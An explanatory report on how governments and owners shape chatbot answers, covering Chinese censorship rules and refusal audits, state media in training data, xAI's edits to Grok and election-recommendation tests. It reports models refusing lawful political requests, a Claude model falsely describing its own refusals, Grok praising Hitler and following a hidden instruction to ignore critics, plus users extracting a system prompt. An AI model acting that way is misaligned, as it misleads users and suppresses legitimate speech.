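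Cost and low demand, rather than state control, could plausibly explain why printing spread late in the Ottoman empire. Arabic letters join up and change shape with their position in a word, so a printer needed hundreds of different pieces of type before selling any books. Chinese publishers avoided this expense by printing from carved blocks. Ottoman readers also already had a supply of books from copyists. Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums* describes Cairo as the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture. The government began printing there in the 1820s, but commercial presses appeared only in the 1850s, which suggests that private investors saw little profit in printing before then.

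Historians have also blamed the copyists, who had reason to resist printing because they stood to lose work. That does not show that they had the power to keep presses out, and the manuscript trade in Cairo continued alongside the new presses. None of these explanations is supported by measurements like those that exist for China, so their relative importance remains uncertain.

The Ottoman case therefore cannot show how long a ban lasts under a single authority, because nobody has established that there was a ban. To blame a gatekeeper for missing books, a historian needs evidence of an order, and preferably of a change in publishing when the order was issued or lifted. The Qing records supply both. Similarly, when a chatbot gives thin answers on a subject, its developer may have filtered out the material, or there may have been little to train it on.

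## State control of chatbots in China and its spread abroad

China has regulated chatbots since 2023, whereas it is uncertain whether an Ottoman government order on printing existed. Researchers have since found that Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than foreign models do. Some foreign models also describe the Chinese government more favourably when users write in Chinese, and some will write a protest flyer against Donald Trump but not against Xi Jinping. The foreign models' behaviour is harder to explain because China's regulator has no direct control over them.

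### The rules since 2023

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. In their peer-reviewed 2026 study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe the measures as an extension of the system China already used for social media. Companies do the censoring, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can fine them or shut them down if they fall short. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

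A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to meet several requirements.

1. **Training data.** The company must make sure that the text its model learns from is lawful.
2. **Test questions.** The CAC reportedly requires between 20,000 and 70,000 of these, which show whether the model gives "safe" answers.
3. **Prompts to refuse.** The company reportedly also needs 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.
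4. **Registration.** Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before launch.
5. **Correction.** The company must screen for illegal content and retrain the model to prevent it. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

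The numbers of questions and prompts come from Ball and Hackemann, who took them from a 2024 report, so the CAC may have changed them since. Unlike an English licenser, who could read a whole manuscript before it went to press, the CAC cannot read a chatbot's answers in advance, so it has to rely on samples and on the developer's own controls.

Pan and Xu cite a CAC count of 238 services registered in 2024. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), gives a total of 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025. The CAC also checks companies after registration. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including 360 had improved their software for blocking political and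 pornographic material.

### From a slogan to a refusal

Developers have to translate vague phrases such as "harming the nation's image" into lists, examples and filters that determine which answers to block. According to Ball and Hackemann, Chinese companies begin by removing problematic documents from the training data and building a database of forbidden keywords. The state also supplies its own text, such as the "mainstream values corpus" from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In 2023 the state blocked Hugging Face, a foreign site where developers share models and data.

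The developer can use the refusal prompts as examples in post-training. The model learns a general pattern from them, so it may also refuse similar but harmless questions. While the model is running, filters can catch some of what the training missed. DeepSeek's service for programmers, for instance, sometimes returns the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, explain why a developer may censor more than the government does. Rulers benefit from some criticism because it reveals corruption and failed policies. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left harsh criticism in place and focused on posts that could lead to collective action. A developer gains nothing from tolerating criticism. If its chatbot writes something forbidden, the regulator may punish the company, whereas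 an unnecessary refusal does it little harm. The editors of the Qianlong Emperor's library had a similar incentive to cut too much.

### Counting refusals

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models with 145 questions about Chinese politics. The subjects came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each model each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama, refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time.

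The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, some of them false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were within the range of the American models.

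Pan and Xu considered explanations other than regulation for the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. If Chinese models were simply weaker, they should have done badly on those too. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language training data were the cause, a model should have behaved very differently in the two languages.

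ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but one model from one developer is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved a causal link. The models they tested are also old. Three of the four Chinese ones date from 2023, and all nine now have successors.

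### Answers that leave things out

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025 they asked it, almost always in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics, each the subject of at least one article that Chinese authorities had censored. DeepSeek returned an error message or a blank reply on only 12 topics (1.9 per cent). On another 72 (11 per cent), the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer contained none of the keywords in the question. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

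Qiu and colleagues then had another DeepSeek model, V3, produce an answer from the reasoning. Words such as "government", "objective" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. This comparison is less convincing than the keyword count because two models will word an answer differently even without censorship. V3 may also have restrictions of its own, so the test could miss some omissions.

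DeepSeek's refusal rates of 1.9 per cent in this test and 36 per cent in Pan and Xu's are not comparable, because the questions differed and the researchers counted refusals differently. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies, whereas Pan and Xu also counted replies stating that the model could not answer. A chatbot's "censorship rate" therefore means little unless researchers say what they counted.

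Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, measured refusals and omissions separately. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Of 156,486 replies, 3.3 per cent were refusals. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often to describe people born in China than people born elsewhere. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out more about them.

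A reply was counted as omitting something, such as an accusation of a crime, only if at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned it. Accusations of a crime met this threshold for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so the finding about Wenxiaoyan rests on few people. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also shorter, so they would leave out more even without censorship, and most of the models used to set the standard were Western.

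Some models from outside China were also most cautious about people from their developers' home countries. Two Russian models refused most often when asked about Russian-born figures. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries. Newer versions have replaced the main models in this study and in Qiu and colleagues', including DeepSeek-V2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

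### The same request in different cities

Liu and colleagues published the most recent of these audits in September 2026. They wrote 216 requests from a citizen who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organising other people, while others only expressed an opinion. Some supported the government and others opposed it. The researchers set every request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused requests in English.

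| Group of models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The activity was the same, so general caution about petitions cannot explain the difference.

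This comparison is stronger than one between Chinese and American models as groups. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the Chinese group's extra refusals were concentrated on political requests rather than other harmful ones. The refusal gap between the groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests, but this difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models.

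The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests for help in organising people and 33 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even among requests that supported the government, organising raised the refusal rate from 24 to 54 per cent. Chinese social media censors make a similar distinction. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, speech those censors often tolerate.

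To check whether the four Chinese models could distinguish criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Doubao refused to classify some, but the other three correctly labelled 95 per cent of the purely critical requests. These three could therefore recognise the distinction that they failed to apply when refusing. This supports the idea that developers err on the side of refusal to avoid punishment, but does not prove it, because safety training on other sensitive subjects could have made the models more likely to refuse political requests in general.

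The models deflected more often in Chinese, giving heavily qualified answers or directing users to official channels in 23 per cent of political replies, compared with 2 per cent in English. The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was also about 42 points smaller in Chinese, and counting deflections as refusals closed only part of that difference. Tests that use only English, or count only open refusals, therefore give an incomplete picture of these models. American companies have since released newer versions of the models in this test, so the results for the American group may be out of date.

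### Restrictions inside the model

Chinese restrictions can reach users abroad when developers build products on a Chinese open-weight model. Downloaded copies of the model keep any refusals it learned in training, though not the filters on its maker's servers. Qiu and colleagues warn that companies may pass on DeepSeek's restrictions without knowing it.

China's state media can also influence foreign companies' models through their training data. For *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected news from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, and articles that newspapers had printed from government scripts. They then searched for matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent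 of the total, which is some 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, which suggests that much of the text had spread to other websites.

A developer who blocked official Chinese sites would therefore still collect much of this text. Rome's Index had little effect where rulers would not enforce it, but scripted news can enter a foreign model without any foreign government's cooperation.

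Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 articles called it a democracy. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable, though less so, which suggests that the effect does not come only from the Chinese language or the articles' subject.

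The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, both translated into the same language. They judged the one originally written in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time. On questions not about China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance. Versions of GPT and Claude showed the same bias on real users' questions.

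Waight and colleagues then studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of one language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press also differ from others in many other ways. But the experiment with Llama shows that state-controlled text can produce this kind of bias. Waight and colleagues also found that official health information, which is not propaganda, influenced what models said about vaccine schedules.

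The models in the *Nature* article, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. Messing, a co-author, reran the tests on newer models and found that the main results held. Every current model he tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media more often than the older ones. Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

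The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to the AP's questions about the research.

### Which leaders a chatbot will criticise

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on the company's decisions about user content, tested whether ten models from six companies would criticise governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

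In March 2026 the Board asked each model seven questions about four leaders or institutions in each place, and repeated each question five times. It asked them all in English from an Australian internet address. Two were requests for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were requests for the model's opinion, and two were requests to justify or joke about violence.

On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones, though the rates varied widely between models. They refused 41 per cent of requests for opinions for each group of countries, and more than 90 per cent of requests about violence regardless of the country.

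| Model | Developer | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Judging by the overall averages, the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused roughly two-thirds of requests about restrictive countries and nearly half of those about permissive ones. The Board ran the models, including DeepSeek's, mainly on American servers with the hosts' optional safety filters off, so DeepSeek's refusals probably came from the models themselves rather than a filter in China.

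Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a protest flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles III every time it was asked, but refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. One of its refusals to criticise Turkey's president included the false claim that it treats every political figure this way "regardless of country". The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanations of its own refusals are unreliable.

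ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the agency had asked several AI companies to respond to the study, but it quoted no responses. The Board tested the models directly, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps add, so people using the apps may see different results. Most of the models now have successors. Meta funds the Board, but the study also criticized Meta's own model, Llama.

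### Law, training data or caution

The Oversight Board could not determine why the models treated countries differently. Legal risk is one possibility, since the companies in the test tell users not to break local laws. Gemini 3 Pro also mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king. But company-wide concern about foreign law would not explain why Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of requests about restrictive countries while Gemini 3 Flash, from the same company, refused none.

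Training data could explain some of the gap, because models learn from what people have written about each country, and criticism of a ruler is rarer where it is a crime. Training data is less likely to explain why Google's two models differ, since developers often train models of the same generation on similar text. Post-training probably explains part of that difference.

Caution about users' safety may explain more of the refusals than general political caution. A protest flyer could put someone in Saudi Arabia in prison, and models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. When they advised against joining protests in restrictive countries, they usually cited the danger and did not praise the government. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested similarly refused 15 per cent of requests for help in organising people, but only 0.5 per cent of requests that expressed an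 opinion. If concern for users is the reason, a repressive law can restrict speech in a free country without any pressure on the developer, because models refuse more often when a place is more dangerous.

Taiwan does not fit this explanation. It is a democracy that protects criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the model may have learned to treat it as sensitive from text about that dispute or from Anthropic's training on political topics.

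## Grok and an owner's control over a chatbot's answers

Outsiders can only guess why an American chatbot treats Taiwan as a sensitive subject, but they know more about what shapes Grok's political answers because its developer, xAI, has admitted to several changes and published some of the instructions behind them. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the social network X, where Grok replies to users in public, and he has repeatedly promised to correct answers he disliked. Some of the changes to Grok gave him what he had asked for, and others embarrassed him.

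### Five months of edits

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within about a week, users who asked it to name the biggest spreader of misinformation, and to show its reasoning, found a revealing line in its system prompt. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out. Nobody writes such a sentence by accident, so the edit was deliberate, but only xAI's word supports the claim that the employee acted alone.

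At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and HBO by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has promoted and that South Africa's government and courts reject. An Associated Press report that month describes a test by Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and received a reply about white genocide. Chatbots usually vary their answers, so the near-identical points in Grok's replies convinced her that someone had written the response into its instructions and made a mistake that triggered it too often.

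xAI deleted the replies. Nearly two days after the change, it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had broken its own policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. According to SpaceDaily, it also promised a round-the-clock monitoring team. Grok itself told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. This fits xAI's admission, though a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

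Musk was publicly involved in the next change to Grok. In June, after a user complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in America as more deadly than left-wing violence, Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. The replies listed in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) include claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". That weekend xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

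By 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter to Musk that Senator Hickenlooper's office published. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness the same day. xAI also took Grok offline for a time.

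Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* quotes a longer apology in which xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model. For 16 hours, the update let outdated code expose Grok to influence from X users' posts. Outside experts blamed the new instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. Both explanations could be right, since both concern text that xAI's systems fed to the model while it was running.

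xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it searched X for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives the company's explanation. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model inferred that its view should match that of xAI or Musk, and looked it up. By 15 July xAI had changed the prompt, and Willison (2025) records the new wording, which told Grok to give its own reasoned perspective. If xAI's account is correct, the owner's opinions reached users without anyone having ordered it.

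Musk did order another change that summer. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own causes.

### What the instructions could and could not move

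*The New York Times* tested how far these edits had shifted Grok's answers overall. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the interface that programmers use. They repeated the questions with system prompts from different dates to recreate Grok's earlier behaviour. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the version from May declined to answer without neutral statistics, while the version from 6 July linked the left with more incidents.

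By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers were more neutral, like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The instructions therefore probably caused much of the slant. Some of the smaller movements may have been chance, because there were only 41 questions and chatbots vary their answers.

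The shift to the left suggests that the owner's power is limited. The Argument contends that it is hard to push a model away from the mostly liberal text it learned from, and that Musk has had little success in trying. Musk made a similar complaint in a July 2025 post, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He wrote that the internet holds far more left-wing rubbish than right-wing rubbish because "The right doesn't write very much!"

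### Grokipedia

Grokipedia supplies some of the missing text. Musk launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with articles written by Grok instead of volunteers. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, argues in the Taipei Times that its purpose is to provide training data for Grok. If so, xAI was moving from the prompt, the easiest control to change, to training data, the most lasting one.

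In *What Did Elon Change?* (2025), Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared almost all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after the launch. Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, and the articles that differed most were on elected officials and controversial topics. Grokipedia also had many more citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. A reader who checked an article on chemistry would probably find nothing odd and might then trust the one on a senator. Venetian printers similarly left most of a book unchanged in their expurgated reprints, though they at least told buyers that someone had revised it.

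Outsiders cannot tell how much of Grokipedia goes into Grok's training data. An edit to the encyclopedia could change Grok's answers months later without any change to a published prompt.

### The 2026 election test

People now turn to Grok for news that no reporter has yet confirmed. In January 2026, hours before Trump announced the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, X users were asking Grok why America was bombing the country, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots*. Grok's biggest scandal of the year concerned the sexualised images of real people, including children, that it made on request. Masnick and Bode follow the resulting arrests and lawsuits. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes Grok's nonsensical replies in August to a technical fault.

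The strongest evidence of a political slant in 2026 came from a test on 21 October, two weeks before the US midterm elections. The research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The researchers told the models to give one name without hedging. Each model answered three times per race, with web search on. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

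| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Named a Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Named a Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |

Headlines reported that Grok chose Republicans 92 per cent of the time and GPT chose Democrats 97 per cent of the time, but those figures exclude refusals and minor candidates. Across all replies, the shares were 66 and 75 per cent.

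Grok's sources help explain its choices. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 per cent of replies, the campaign group Turning Point Action in 23 per cent, and X in 41 per cent. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. When the researchers switched off search for 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from its training, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found.

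A larger test without search fits his conclusion. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. However, the researchers also listed the candidates' names in this version, so search was not the only thing they changed.

None of this shows that Musk or xAI arranged the result. Musk has a motive, having given more than $445 million to support Republican candidates, but GPT leaned at least as heavily the other way, and nobody is known to have ordered that. Convovo also found that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These could be political instructions or a description of how to use the search tool.

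### Deliberate, accidental or unknown

xAI made several changes on purpose without wanting what followed, so the table lists each edit separately from its result.

| Episode | How long it lasted | The edit | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | until users exposed it | deliberate, by one employee according to xAI | as its writer intended |
| May 2025: "white genocide" replies | several hours | deliberate, unauthorised according to xAI | probably spread to other subjects by accident |
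| July 2025: "politically incorrect" instructions | removed on 8 July, back by 15 July | deliberate | moved many answers to the right |
| July 2025: praise of Hitler | 16 hours | a faulty update, according to xAI | accidental |
| July 2025: searches for Musk's views | less than a week | none, according to xAI | accidental |
| Summer 2025: greatest threat to the West | unknown | deliberate, announced by Musk | as he intended |
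| From October 2025: Grokipedia | open-ended | deliberate | effect on Grok unknown |
| October 2026: Republican recommendations | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026), in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, group the 2025 episodes with Chinese and American government rules as attempts to capture the platforms people use to find information. Control of Grok was incomplete that year. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. When Fortune's reporter asked it in February whether Musk spread disinformation, it said yes.

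### What a subtler change would look like

Outsiders caught the early edits within hours or days because they were crude. One reply about a baseball player's pay, for example, included a passage about South Africa. Grok's replies on X are also public, so strangers could compare dozens of them and see that they made the same points, whereas someone who gets an odd answer in a private chat has nothing to compare it with. Users could also read Grok's instructions, which they got the model to reveal in February and found on GitHub from May. On 8 July, the day of the Hitler posts, Fortune (2025) linked Grok's move to the right to a particular new instruction. In eighteenth-century Paris, by contrast, Le Breton's cuts to the *Encyclopédie* went unnoticed until Diderot happened to look up one of his own articles.

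Publishing the prompt reveals only one of the places where an owner can intervene. Besides training and filters, Faddoul points to web search, which determines what the model reads before it answers. An owner who had learned from the events of 2025 would leave the prompt alone and adjust the search system to rank friendly sources slightly higher. This could have a large effect without any instruction mentioning a party, since Grok's recommendations in the Convovo test changed completely depending on whether it could search. A careful owner would also make the change gradually, limit it to a few subjects, and alter what answers emphasise without adding false statements.

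An audit of ChatGPT suggests that a chatbot's slant can be small but real. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that Princeton researchers recruited 160 users in five states in the last days before the midterms. Through each user's own account, ChatGPT answered the same political questions twice with its memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

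Scores for an answer with memory and one without it differed by about 0.1 points more than scores for two answers without it. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's party. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly changed. No user could have seen this in a single reply, and the researchers detected it only because they had four answers to every question. The results are preliminary, and chatbots judged the answers.

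Detecting a gradual change by an owner would require a record of past answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) shows one way to build one. The researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, so they could compare answers before and after each update. This method would reveal a change applied to all users but could miss one that depended on who was asking.

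### Grok beside its rivals

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left, and the study did not find Grok to be the most right-wing. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later 2025 assessment of models released by the end of that summer, in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of all.

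*Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that sells AI testing software, placed four models slightly left of centre, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. It also found that Grok was harsher on Musk's companies than the other models were. Promptfoo measured how strongly models agreed with set statements, while another audit measured how answers struck ordinary readers, so the two can rank the same chatbot differently.

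These results are hard to reconcile with Grok's Republican choices in October 2026. However, the results came from earlier versions of Grok and open-ended questions, while Convovo required the model to choose and let it search. A chatbot can sound moderate when discussing tax policy and still favour one party when it has to name a candidate.

A chatbot's accuracy is a separate question from its owner's control over its answers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models on voting information. Grok 4.3 gave accurate and complete answers 66 per cent of the time, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64 per cent and well behind GPT-5.5 at 89 per cent. Across the whole test, 16 per cent of answers were correct but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline. Most of these omissions are probably mistakes, but they would make a deliberate omission easier to hide.

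### Whether a slanted chatbot changes minds

In *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 national elections. They randomly assigned each person to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and measured support on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements in earlier elections. The one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering relevant factual claims and evidence, some of which were false. Those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims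 in all three countries.

Faddoul overstated the *Nature* study's findings in writing that it showed chatbots swaying moderate and undecided voters "with remarkable ease". A four-point shift on a 100-point scale leaves most people supporting the same candidate, although it could matter in a close race.

In a study published in *Science* the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Post-training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered much less. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, and 36 to 42 per cent of their effect remained a month later. The methods that made the chatbots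 most persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These results suggest that an owner would not need the best model to persuade people, since post-training gave the biggest gains.

Both studies used chatbots instructed to persuade, so they provide little evidence about chatbots that favor one side without being told to. Yujin Potter and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024). They had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with ordinary models that had no instructions to take sides. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The study compared answers before and after the conversations, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

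In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, a conservative or, for comparison, a neutral chatbot, without saying which. The participants formed opinions on little-known issues and divided a city's budget between services. People who had used a biased chatbot moved towards its position even when it conflicted with their own party's. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The sample was small, and people are easier to influence on subjects they have never considered, but they are also most likely to consult a chatbot on those subjects.

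Daily use differs from these experiments in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. The researchers recruited people to discuss politics, whereas only 8 per cent of American adults told Pew that they get election information from chatbots. Another poll, by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, put the share at up to 40 per cent. Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and campaigns. Consumer apps are more cautious than the API. ChatGPT and Grok's own app refused to answer Convovo's question, and the Princeton researchers found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to people who had asked for voting advice. However, the effect could be larger among people who ask the same chatbot about everything for years, and no experiment has followed such people.

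### Newspaper owners and other defences

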